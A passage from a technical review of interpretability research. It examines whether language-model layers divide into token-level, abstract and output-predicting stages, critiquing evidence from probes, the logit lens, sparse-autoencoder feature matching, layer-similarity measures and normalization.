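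This test is about features, because the word is identical in both sentences and only the context separates its meanings. But the effect is small. The plotted accuracies run from roughly 52% to 63%, and chance is 50%. The sense of a single word is also only modestly abstract. These probes suggest that context-dependent meaning is easiest to read out from the middle layers, but they provide little evidence that abstract features dominate there.

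### Late layers: the prediction takes shape

With the logit lens, Lad and colleagues calculated the entropy of the next-token distribution at each layer. It stayed high through the early and middle layers and then declined steadily from around the midpoint. The KL divergence from the final prediction fell over the same range. (One sentence in the paper calls this divergence low in the early layers, which is probably a slip, since the next section describes it as falling from the middle onwards.)

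Some of this decline is guaranteed in any network, since the lens gives the model's actual output at the last layer and the divergence there has to be zero. The decline is informative only in where it starts and how gradual it is.

The neuron counts are better evidence. Like Geva and colleagues, Lad and colleagues read each MLP neuron's output vector through the unembedding matrix. The product $W_U w_{\text{out}}$ lists how much the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's score, and they looked at the shape of this list:

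- A prediction neuron strongly raises a few tokens and barely affects the rest, so the numbers have heavy tails (high kurtosis) and lean to the positive side (positive skew).
- A suppression neuron strongly lowers a few tokens, so the tails are heavy but the skew is negative.

Across the 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint and became more common in later layers. Near the end, they became less common and suppression neurons outnumbered them. Most SAE depth profiles don't classify units by their output, as this analysis does. The analysis uses no learned dictionary, so SAE training cannot be the only source of the output-predicting part of the division. The result agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that predictive neurons are in the upper layers.

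These neurons are still a minority, making up at most about 3% of a layer's neurons in the plots for the GPT-2 models, 10% for Pythia and 25% for Phi. The method counts only direct effects on the output. An early neuron that promotes "Paris" through several later layers wouldn't be counted, so the near absence of prediction neurons in early layers doesn't show that those layers have no role in choosing the output.

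Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the later half of the network made the final distribution narrower than in the unmodified model. So these layers do sharpen predictions, although the experiment doesn't show that suppression neurons are the cause. In all 16 models, MLP outputs became larger towards the end of the network, but their size doesn't show what information they add.

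In the swap experiment, Lad and colleagues also compared a moved layer's output with the normal output of the layer it replaced, using GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. The similarity fell sharply about halfway through the models, which they interpret as the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. The attention heads' outputs grew more alike in the later half of GPT-2 XL but became nearly unrelated in the later half of Pythia.

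### How much of this is about features

Only three of these signatures, the word-assembling head, the word-sense probes and the neuron counts, give much evidence about what layers represent. Deletion, CKA and output size show that layers differ in importance, similarity and scale, which is compatible with many accounts of the features inside them.

A single token can produce phases. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide models into three phases, with boundaries at about 20% and 85% of depth. They trace the boundaries to the first token's vector, which grows to hundreds or thousands of times the usual size and later shrinks back. When they removed what the first MLP adds to that token in Llama 3 8B, the attention sinks disappeared, and so did the middle-layer "compression", in which nearly all the variation in a text's vectors lies along one direction. A researcher who saw only the compression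 curve might mistake it for a change from concrete to abstract features.

Lad and colleagues write that the boundaries between their proposed stages are approximate and that several stages may occur within one layer. They describe average trends and note that individual tokens may follow other paths. They did not work out why models differ. Other researchers count the stages differently. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), for example, proposes three stages: conceptualization, reasoning and textualization.

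Some evidence supports the caveat about tokens. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) switched off attention updates from a chosen layer of Pythia-410M onwards, at every position except the last. Predictions generally changed less when the starting layer was later, but the pattern differed between two words in the same sentence, "recognition" and "symbolic". They present results for only two prompts, which is too few to measure how much tokens vary.

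### Removing middle-layer components in reasoning tasks

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, looked for more abstract content in the middle layers. They wrote word sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA ("cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil"), using two vocabularies with no words in common. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of a third. They trained a linear probe to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it on the other.

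The probe used what each layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the accumulated total. In Qwen3-8B, it did best on the middle layers, and across those layers a second probe became worse at identifying the last visible word. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about tokens into information about rules.

This is stronger evidence of abstraction than the word-sense probes, because shared words can't explain the transfer. But a probe could reach 50% accuracy, well above the one in six expected by chance, by recognizing only the repetitions among the three visible words rather than the whole rule. The six patterns consist of three openings (AAB, ABA and ABB) with two endings each. A poor result for word identity means only that the middle layers *add* little information about the word, and the residual stream may still carry that information.

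Zhang and colleagues scored attention heads by how they interact. They recorded the size of each head's output at every step while the model solved ten math problems. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information about the next step was available only from the two together (composition) and how much either head carried alone (preservation). Heads that scored higher on composition were concentrated in the middle layers. To test causes, they then removed heads in three orders and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Accuracy fell most when they removed composition heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed preservation heads first.

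So the score identifies heads that matter for this task. The experiment doesn't show that the middle layers matter more than the first and last layers, because it left those out and ranked heads by score rather than depth. The score also uses only the size of each head's output, so it can't show that a head handles abstract content.

A separate set of tests did compare layers. Zhang and colleagues removed a source layer $s$, or subtracted its contribution from the input to a later layer $l$, and measured how much the later layer's update $\Delta_l$ changed:

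$$D(s, l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}$$

Here $\tilde{\Delta}_l$ is the update after the intervention, so a value of 0.5 means the change was half as large as the normal update. Source layers in the middle tended to cause the biggest changes. One version skipped a layer only while the model read the prompt, and skipping middle layers still affected the text it generated afterwards.

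The apparent conflict with Lad and colleagues, who could delete middle layers with little harm, may arise because the two studies measured different things. Lad and colleagues tested next-token prediction on ordinary text, which often requires little reasoning, while $D$ measures changes inside the network whether or not they alter the output. If neighboring layers correct each other, as Patrawala and colleagues found, removing one could change the next layer's update a lot but the output only a little.

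Zhang and colleagues report the same qualitative pattern in five models, but the details vary a lot. Composition heads are in the early to middle layers of Qwen3-4B, alternate with preservation heads in Llama-3.1-8B, and form a broad and noisy region in Gemma3-12B. The researchers count each of these as support because the region is never at the very edge of the network, but that standard is loose and would be easy to meet.

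### Biases in the logit lens and in probes

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to decode the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B into its nearest tokens, and found what looks like a clear three-part division. In an example about the Fourier transform, layers 0 to 6 mostly gave the input word, layers 21 to 26 gave the next word or something close to it, and many of the layers between gave fragments such as "BoxDecoration". Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the shift from input to output came at around layer 17.

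The early and late stages of this division are almost inevitable in Gemma-2-2B because it uses the same embedding matrix for input and output. Its vectors start as the input token's row of that matrix, and training pushes them to end near the next token's row. The nonsense that the logit lens produces in the middle layers could come from abstract features, or from the lens's usual difficulty with layers that use different coordinates from the output. A later method, the tuned lens, reduces this problem by fitting a correction for each layer, but the correction is learned and could itself affect the comparison between layers.

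Lys and colleagues found no single layer where the shift from input to output happens. In their example, the position of "chord" already decoded to the next word, "into", at layer 18, while the position of "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20. This supports the view that the shift occurs with depth, but it also supports the warning that an average curve can hide differences between tokens.

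Probes can also mislead because the best depth found depends on which depths the researchers test. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that probes for whether an answer is correct worked best at 60–70% of depth in five models, and presents this as support for a division into early, middle and late. But 60% was the shallowest depth tested, and one model did best there, so that model's true peak could be earlier.

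Information may still be present after probe accuracy falls from its peak. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) found that probes for Greek sentence structure peaked in the middle layers and dropped towards chance at the end. As its title indicates, the paper holds that the late layers put syntax into a new format rather than losing it.

Measures of the vectors' shape can be just as ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the vectors occupy locally and found a dip in the middle layers, which they linked to abstract rules. Kowshik and Loftus (2024), in *Transformer Stages*, summarize earlier work by Emily Cheng and colleagues, who found a peak in the middle layers and also linked it to abstraction. Both results may be correct, since the studies used different texts and estimators, but the measure isn't strong evidence of abstraction if researchers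 interpret both a dip and a peak as signs of it.

Researchers can avoid some of this ambiguity by using artificial data, whose hidden structure they know in advance. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained transformers on a synthetic language with a known hierarchy. By the end of training, the deepest hidden information was in the middle of the network, and the later half gradually refined the prediction. Ordinary training can therefore produce abstract middle layers and predictive later layers without any sparse autoencoder, at least when the data is hierarchical.

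## Do feature types change gradually or in steps?

A model has stages if most of the change in its features happens at a few layers, with little change in between. Suppose the share of abstract features rises from 10% at layer 1 to 70% at layer 24. An even rise would add about 2.6 percentage points per layer. A model with stages might instead gain 25 points at layer 6, another 25 at layer 17, and about half a point at each of the others. The endpoints are the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the change at each layer to tell them apart.

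### Two misleading patterns

Individual features can change abruptly in a model that has no stages. Suppose a 24-layer model has 1,000 features, each of which switches from token-level to abstract in a single layer. If the switch points are spread evenly over layers 7 to 18, about 83 features switch at each of those layers, and the abstract share rises steadily from zero at layer 6 to 50% at layer 12 and 100% at layer 18. A stage boundary would require a large share of the features to switch at the same layer.

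The opposite mistake is to find boundaries in a gradual change. Suppose each layer of another 24-layer model moves the representation one equal step along a straight line. A researcher then runs k-means, which sorts points into $k$ groups so that each point is as close as possible to the center of its group. If the researcher sets $k = 3$, the algorithm returns layers 1–8, 9–16 and 17–24, even though the step from layer 8 to layer 9 is the same size as the step from 7 to 8.

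The three clusters would even look well supported, since they account for 89% of the variation (the squared distances to their centers add up to 126, compared with 1,150 for a single center). But two clusters would account for 75% and four for 94%, with equally neat blocks. Clustering can't show that a model has three stages unless the researcher also checks that the change is larger at the boundaries than elsewhere. The same applies to the blocks in CKA maps and the three clusters that researchers report for the subspaces of dense latents.

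### Matching latents by when they fire

A depth profile counts the features of each type at each layer, but it can't show whether the same features changed type or new features replaced old ones. To find out, researchers have to match latents between SAEs that were trained separately.

In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 Small and its RES-JB SAEs, and calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers. A latent "passes through" if its correlation with some latent in the next layer is at least 0.95, and "disappears" if not. A latent "appears" if no latent in the previous layer correlates with it that strongly.

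More than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. Such constant turnover doesn't look like a few stable stages with short transitions between them. But the 0.95 threshold for counting two latents as the same is strict. One group of related latents began with a latent for "evidence" of any kind at layer 2 and included one for evidence in court cases at layer 4. A latent that narrows like this would count as one disappearance and one appearance, even if the model had only refined a feature. Some new latents were combinations of old ones. For example, a layer 2 latent for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 latents did, one for Baltic countries and one for place names, especially Estonian ones.

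Some latents hardly changed between layers. The researchers followed one for the word "panic" from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 between adjacent layers. Its automatically generated labels still varied, from "instances of the word 'panic'" to "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". Anyone who classified these latents by label might have reported a change from a token-level feature to an abstract one.

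A latent could also seem to disappear because the next SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's vector that that layer's SAE did not reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. But they searched along each feature's old direction, so they could have missed a feature whose direction had changed.

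### Matching latents by their weights

Researchers can also match latents without running the model on any text. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which pairs every latent at one layer with exactly one latent at another. In its simplest form, it compares decoder vectors and chooses the pairing $\pi$ that makes the total squared distance as small as possible:

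$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \lVert d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \rVert^2$$

The vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth, while the decoder vectors stay about the same length. For Gemma-2-2B, Balagansky and colleagues used the Gemma Scope SAEs, in which each latent fires only when its input exceeds a learned threshold. These thresholds grow as the residual stream vectors get longer, so the researchers multiplied each decoder vector by its latent's threshold and divided the encoder weights by it before matching. This rescaling improved the matches.

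They then asked a language model whether the labels of matched latents meant the same thing. Almost no pairs did in the early layers, and the share began to rise only after layer 10. The researchers attribute this apparent stage boundary mainly to the SAEs. In the standard Gemma Scope set, L0 varies widely across the first layers (102, 108, 141, 59 and 125 at layers 0 to 4). When they chose SAEs with more similar L0, the matched latents reconstructed the next layer much better.

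Uneven L0 can't be the whole explanation, though, because the values from layer 5 to layer 9 (68, 70, 69, 71 and 73) are about as even as those in the later layers where matching works well. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their labels hard to compare. They found that matched latents in early layers sometimes fired together even though their labels disagreed, which fits this suggestion.

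The study also used SAE Match to pair latents in layers 10, 12 and 20 with latents in every later layer. The similarity of their labels declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers, whereas a boundary within that range should have caused a sudden drop. But SAE Match pairs every latent with another, even when the match is poor, and can't represent one latent splitting into two, so it isn't well suited to measuring how many features a layer creates.

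Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule and matched backwards. For a latent with decoder vector $f$ at some layer, they searched three sets of latents for the most similar decoder vector: those of the previous residual stream, the layer's MLP output and its attention output. The score for each source $P$ is the highest cosine similarity,

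$$s(P) = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

where all vectors have length 1. Linking these matches from layer to layer gives a "flow graph" of a feature's history. The researchers then checked which of the matched predecessors were active at the same time as the latent. If only the MLP match was active, they classed the latent as coming from the MLP, and if none was, as coming "from nowhere".

When Laptev and colleagues plotted these classes for Gemma-2-2B, they saw three parts. Origins were uncertain in layers 0–5 and fairly stable in layers 6–15. In layers 16–25, more latents came from the previous residual stream, and fewer from the MLP after layer 18. They read these approximate boundaries off the plot and did not test whether two or four parts would fit just as well. The first boundary is also suspect. They took their labels from Neuronpedia, which hosts the standard Gemma Scope set. If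 they used that set, the uncertain part ends almost exactly where L0 evens out.

With other measures, the main change in Gemma-2-2B appears at different depths. Lin and colleagues' nonlocality curve levels off around layers 13 to 16, and Lys and colleagues put the shift from input to output around layer 17. These measures differ enough that each could have its own sharp boundary. But together with the matching results, they fit a broad change over the middle of the network at least as well as a step at one layer.

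### Sharing one dictionary across layers

Matching latents between two SAEs can fail because the SAEs learned different latents, even if the model's features were the same. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* avoids this problem by using one SAE for all layers and treating the vector at each layer as a separate training example. The same latent can then fire at layer 3, layer 20 or both, so no matching is needed.

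The researchers measured the spread of each latent's activity across layers as the variance of the layer number. They tested Pythia, GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters on 10 million tokens. Taking all tokens together, the variance within a single latent was 54% to 88% of the total variance over all latents. The figure would be about 11% if each latent fired evenly within one third of the layers and nowhere else. This rules out a strict three-part division, in which each stage has its own latents.

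For a single token, however, the spread was only about 1% to 10% of the latent's overall spread. A latent often fires at just one layer for one token and at a different layer for another. As in the example of the 1,000 features, changes that are abrupt in each case average out to a gradual one.

The researchers had expected latents to switch on and stay on, since the residual stream preserves information. They may not do so partly because each vector could have only 32 active latents, so a latent could drop out when others became stronger, even though its information was still there. A shared dictionary also assumes that the model uses the same coordinates at every layer. When the researchers corrected for this with the tuned lens, the 54–88% fell to about 37–41% in the Pythia models they tested, still well above 11%. But these figures can't show that a latent has the same meaning at layer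 3 as at layer 20.

A crosscoder also shares its latents between layers, but it has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Each latent has a single activation for all the layers. The developers of the multi-layer SAE first tried a similar design but abandoned it, partly because it didn't let them plot a latent's activity against depth.

Researchers can instead compare the size of a latent's weights at each layer, but this may be misleading. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that the weights are spread roughly evenly over the layers, while each latent depends on only one or two layers on average. A researcher who looked only at the weights would conclude that most features extend through the network, even though tests of dependence suggest that most are local.

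### A sharp change after the first layer

Cho and colleagues compared whole dictionaries as well as individual latents. For each layer, they found the 50 directions along which the decoder vectors vary most. These directions span a subspace, and the researchers measured how well the subspaces of adjacent layers line up:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{50} \sum_{i=1}^{50} \cos \theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces, so identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0.

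| Layers compared | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Later pairs (mean) | 0.92 | 0.51 |

Two unrelated subspaces of this size would score about 0.22 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 0.12 in Gemma's 2,304. GPT-2's main directions at layer 0 are therefore almost unrelated to those at layer 1, and they hardly change after that. This change between layers 0 and 1 is the clearest step in any of the cross-layer results, and the researchers did not choose its position in advance. Cho and colleagues attribute it to the lack of context at layer 0. But the step separates one layer from all the others, so it supports a division into two parts rather than three.

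Gemma's main directions also change most after layer 0, but they keep changing throughout the later layers, where its scores are well above chance but far below GPT-2's. Cho and colleagues report only an average for these later layers, which could hide a second boundary.

Individual latents, however, seem to change mostly in the first few layers. Cho and colleagues counted a latent as matched if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 with some decoder vector in the next layer. In Gemma, 82.8% of layer 0 latents had no match in layer 1, and 51.9% of layer 1 latents had no match in layer 2. In later layers, fewer than 5% had no match, although the subspace as a whole kept shifting.

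The loose threshold is part of the explanation. A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. If every latent turned by 60 degrees at each layer, into directions the previous layer had not used, all of them would still count as matched, but the subspaces would score only 0.5. Some matches may also be accidental. The threshold is three times the average similarity of random pairs, but each latent is matched to the most similar of 16,384 candidates, which would be well above average even by chance.

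The subspace could also shift without any latent changing. If the decoder vectors vary about equally along 100 directions, small differences decide which 50 count as the main ones. Two neighboring layers might then share only 25 of their 50, and the alignment would again be 0.5, even if every latent had an exact copy in the next layer. Deciding between these explanations would require the full distribution of match similarities. If most are near 0.9, the latents persist and the choice of main directions is unstable, whereas if most are near 0.4, the latents are changing steadily.

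In GPT-2, the two measures disagree in the opposite way. The subspaces line up almost perfectly in later layers, yet 30–40% of latents have no match. The amount of change between layers 0 and 1 also depends on the measure. When latents were matched by direction, 86.8% of those in layer 0 had no match in layer 1, but the "panic" latent that Balcells and colleagues followed fired on nearly the same tokens in both layers. The directions a model uses may therefore change a lot without much change in the types of feature it represents.

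Cho and colleagues also found that single-token latents scored 2.7 times higher on persistence across layers than other latents. Token-level features may therefore be rarer after the first layer but still persist across layers.

### Measuring the steps without a dictionary

Researchers can avoid both matching and SAE training by measuring how far each layer turns the residual-stream vector. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, calculated the angle between each token's vectors before and after every layer of the 24-layer Pythia-410M. The first and last layers turned the vector by nearly 90 degrees, while the layers between them turned it by fairly equal angles of around 26 degrees.

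Liu and colleagues grouped individual tokens by the sequence of their angles and found two groups. In one, with 99.6% of the tokens, the middle layers made roughly even changes, so the gradual change was not just an average over tokens that jump at different layers. In the other, the middle layers changed almost nothing, and the tokens that the researchers inspected were the first in their documents. Other model sizes and families behaved similarly.

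Liu and colleagues also compared Pythia models of different depths. The average turn in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to depth, so a model with twice as many layers made turns about half as large. If each layer added a new level of abstraction, deeper models should instead have extra levels after the ones they share with shallower models. The first and last layers made large turns in models of every depth. Liu and colleagues conclude that most middle layers do similar work and reduce the error by averaging.

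These results support the view that the first and last layers are special, but not that there is a boundary inside the network. Small, even steps can still produce very different early, middle and late representations, so layers 2 and 22 need not be alike. If 22 layers each turn a vector by 26 degrees in a fresh direction, the final vector is about 84 degrees from the first, and almost nothing of the original direction is left. Rotation also measures only the amount of change, so a layer could begin writing a different type of feature without turning the vector any further than its neighbors do.

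In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) used a similar measure and reported three phases in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They averaged the vectors within each of 150 short prompts and calculated the cosine similarity between adjacent layers. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.35–0.55 in the first phase, 0.70–0.85 in the second and 0.60–0.70 in the third. In untrained models, it was above 0.92 throughout.

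Pandey and colleagues placed the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth in every model. They present the agreement between models as a finding, but the boundaries match because they were set in advance. The first boundary also fits their results poorly, since the paths of the vectors bent most at around 20–45% of depth, a range that starts before the boundary and continues well past it. The paper also needs some caution because one figure's caption refers to "mock data" and gives a ratio of 6.5, while the text gives 4.9 to 5.6 for the three models. The results still show large change early, less in the middle and slightly more at the end, which agrees with Liu and colleagues but doesn't show where any phase begins.

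*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* used data to place its boundaries, but it started from the hypothesis that there are three stages. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B the same reasoning questions in English and four other languages. The similarity between two translations of one question rose in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell at the end. The similarity between different questions in one language fell, stayed low and then rose. This is good evidence that the middle layers depend more on a question's content and less on its language, which fits the idea that features there are abstract.

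The rules for the boundaries are much weaker. The first stage ends at the first layer where the similarity curve starts bending the other way. A small wiggle could cause this, and on a smooth rise the boundary would fall in the middle rather than at the end. In the examples the paper lists, this rule gives a first stage of only two or three layers. For the later boundary, the researchers look for "idle" layers, whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.94 with those of the next layer. They chose 0.94 because the similarity usually peaks at around 0.95. The idle layers amount to a fourth stage, which Qwen2 lacks on some datasets. The number of stages was therefore partly assumed and partly determined by the threshold.

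### Sudden changes in particular tasks

The most convincing jumps between adjacent layers come from narrow tasks. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to five models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families and studied the vectors at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Isotropy, a measure of how evenly these vectors vary in all directions, rose slowly with depth and then dropped between two neighboring layers, where the vectors separated into clusters by answer letter. On one set of science questions, reading Qwen3-8B's answer directly from the intermediate vector gave 33% accuracy at layer 23 and 96% at layer 24.

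To test whether this change matters, they also removed the ten directions along which the vectors vary most, at layers around the drop. Removing them before the drop had little effect, but removing them just after it cut accuracy by as much as 40%. Qwen3-8B lost little accuracy, because its later layers rebuilt the clusters. The answer therefore depends on those directions right after the drop, but this doesn't establish that the loss of isotropy itself matters, since the directions that vary most at that point may be the ones that hold the answer.

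Coskun and colleagues didn't fix the number of steps in advance, but they focused on one pair of layers per model and chose it partly by looking at the curves. They acknowledge that Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B show several shifts. The data do show a sudden change, but describing each model as having a single cliff is partly the researchers' choice.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) found another jump in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They added a concept vector to a model's activations at one of ten token positions, without changing the text, and asked the model which position they had altered. At each layer, they clustered the activations at the end of the prompt and measured how well the clusters identified the altered position. Accuracy rose sharply from one layer to the next, at layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 in Gemma-3-12B.

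In each model, one or two attention heads in that layer were largely responsible. When Zou and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from an unaltered run, the model identified the position less accurately. When they redirected the heads' attention to another position, the model most often named that one instead. They found this step in the data and identified a mechanism for it, which is more than the studies of general phases provide. But the step consists of a few heads copying one piece of information to the end of the prompt, much like a single feature switching in the 1,000-feature example.

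Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, and both place the jump at layer 17 (if they number the layers the same way). This may be a sign of a boundary that extends beyond these tasks, or it may reflect how similar the tasks are, since both require the model to pick one label from a list and report it. In the introspection task, the vectors began to show whether the model would report any position several layers before they showed which one, so the changes did not all happen together even within one task.

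## Does the pattern hold across model families, sizes and training?

Different models could share the order of the feature types, their positions or their proportions. They share the order if token-level features come before abstract ones, and abstract ones before output-predicting ones. They share the positions if the changes happen at the same fraction of the network's depth, and the proportions if each type makes up a similar share of the features at matching depths. In the 16 models that Lad and colleagues studied, prediction neurons appeared at fairly similar fractions of the network's depth, but their share of a layer's neurons differed widely between families.

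### Layer number or fraction of depth

Suppose abstract features first outnumber token-level ones at layer 6 of a 12-layer model. In a 48-layer model, this might happen at layer 6 again if building abstract features takes a fixed number of layers, or at layer 24 if the deeper model spreads the same work over more layers. Comparing the two models at half depth, rather than both at layer 6, is fairer only if deeper models spread the work out.

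Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this with two Qwen 2.5 models, which have 28 and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f$ to predict the larger model's vector from the smaller model's, and measured the relative error:

$$\frac{\lVert h_{\text{large}} - f(h_{\text{small}}) \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{large}} \rVert}$$

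Layers in the small model best predicted layers at the same relative depth in the large one, so layer 14 matched about layer 24. If the number of steps were fixed, layer 14 would have best predicted layer 14, and the large model's last 20 layers would have been hard to predict. The result agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that layers make smaller turns in deeper models.

The test covers only one pair of models, and it doesn't classify features. Both models also start from the same tokens and end with similar predictions. Any two models that move steadily from the tokens to the predictions might match best at equal fractions of depth, whatever features they use in between.

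The large changes that Cho and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found at the ends of the network seem to follow layer number rather than relative depth, since they stayed at the first or last layer in models of different depths. On a plot of relative depth, one layer takes up 8% of the horizontal axis for a 12-layer model but only 2% for a 48-layer one, so an early stage that was always one layer long would seem to shrink as models get deeper. Researchers should probably plot profiles both by layer number and by relative depth.

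### Does the order hold in different families?

The early part of the pattern has the broadest support. Cho and colleagues analyzed 3.9 million latents from six models and three SAE families, and found that single-token latents were concentrated in early layers. Lin and colleagues' nonlocality curves also had similar shapes in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

Cho and colleagues then set single-token latents to zero. This lowered the model's score for the latent's own token in 178 of 208 combinations of model, layer and SAE family. In early layers, zeroing the latents mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while in late layers it changed the output directly. So latents with the same kind of trigger can have different roles at different depths. The size of the effects varied more between SAE families than between model sizes.

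Output measures are less consistent across models. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports that their depth patterns vary with the architecture. Gemma's tied embeddings may be part of the reason.

Csordás and colleagues found a sharp change halfway through Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They measured the size of each layer's contribution relative to the size of the residual stream. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half, dropped around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. At about the same depth as the drop, layers switched from mostly canceling what was in the stream to strengthening it, and logit lens predictions began to approach the model's final prediction.

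They also skipped layers at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping second-half layers had little effect, except for a few near the top, so most of these layers seem to refine the current prediction rather than build features that later tokens use. This supports an output-predicting stage in a much larger model than most SAE studies cover, but it divides the model into two parts rather than three. The main results come from only ten math problems. In the models Liu and colleagues studied, the middle layers made turns of fairly similar size, so a sharp drop at the midpoint may not be general.

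### Similar early and late layers in thirteen models

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, looked for redundant layers in thirteen models from six families, with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. They ran 512 short texts through each model, averaged the vectors within each text, and used CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of layers. They describe three phases: a few early layers, a large middle block and a late group. They also report that early and late layers resemble each other. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, layers 0–2 formed one group with the late layers. The paper gives the late layers as 19–27 in one passage, about a third of the network, and as 25–27 in another, about a tenth.

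The similarity between the two ends agrees with the partial return of early features that Sawmya and colleagues found in Pythia-12B. But the paper's main statistic is weaker evidence than it appears. Usama and Jung counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 and found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many among non-adjacent layers as among adjacent ones. A 36-layer model has 35 adjacent pairs and 595 others, so the ratio would be 17 if every pair passed. Converting their counts into shares gives a different picture:

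| Model | Layers | Reported ratio | Adjacent pairs that pass | Other pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 12.0 | 100% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 15.9 | 100% | 93% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32 | 12.1 | 100% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.1 | 97% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4.8 | 96% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 3.6 | 91% | 19% |

Adjacent layers are at least as likely to be similar in all six models. In Gemma-2-2B, every pair of layers passes the similarity threshold, so this threshold shows no blocks. In Qwen3-4B, most distant layers differ. The families therefore vary a lot, and the high ratios come from the models whose layers are hardest to tell apart.

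Averaging over a text's tokens also removes most of the information about individual tokens, so these comparisons can't show where abstract features replace token-level ones. The grouping algorithm did not find three phases, because Usama and Jung set the number of groups according to how much they wanted to compress the model. To halve the depth of Qwen2.5-7B, they used 14 groups.

### Could normalization produce the division?

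Usama and Jung attribute the three phases to pre-layer normalization (Pre-LN), which all thirteen models use. Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. In a Pre-LN model, each block (attention or MLP) reads a normalized copy of the residual stream and adds its output to the original:

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + f_\ell(\text{LN}(x_\ell))$$

The stream itself is never rescaled between layers, so it grows. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length after $L$ layers is $L$, so the typical length is about $\sqrt{L}$. After 4 layers the stream has a length of about 2, and adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by 27 degrees. After 49 layers its length is about 7, and the same addition turns it by only 8 degrees, so a late layer has to write a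 larger vector to turn the stream by the same angle.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, describe a related effect on how layers respond to their input. A small change in the input changes a Pre-LN block's result by

$$\frac{\partial x_{\ell+1}}{\partial x_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell(\text{LN}(x_\ell))}{\partial x_\ell}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the change as it is. Normalization divides by the size of the stream, so the other term tends to shrink as the stream grows. Deep layers then come close to passing their input through unchanged.

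The best evidence that normalization matters comes from a controlled comparison in the same paper, in which Sun and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized. With Pre-LN, the deep layers resembled each other, and removing most layers after the first did little harm. With Post-LN, which normalizes the residual stream after each addition, it was the early layers that resembled each other and could be removed with little harm. The placement of normalization can therefore reverse whether the early or deep layers matter more. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that the variance of the activations stays mostly constant with depth under Post-LN but can grow exponentially under Pre-LN.

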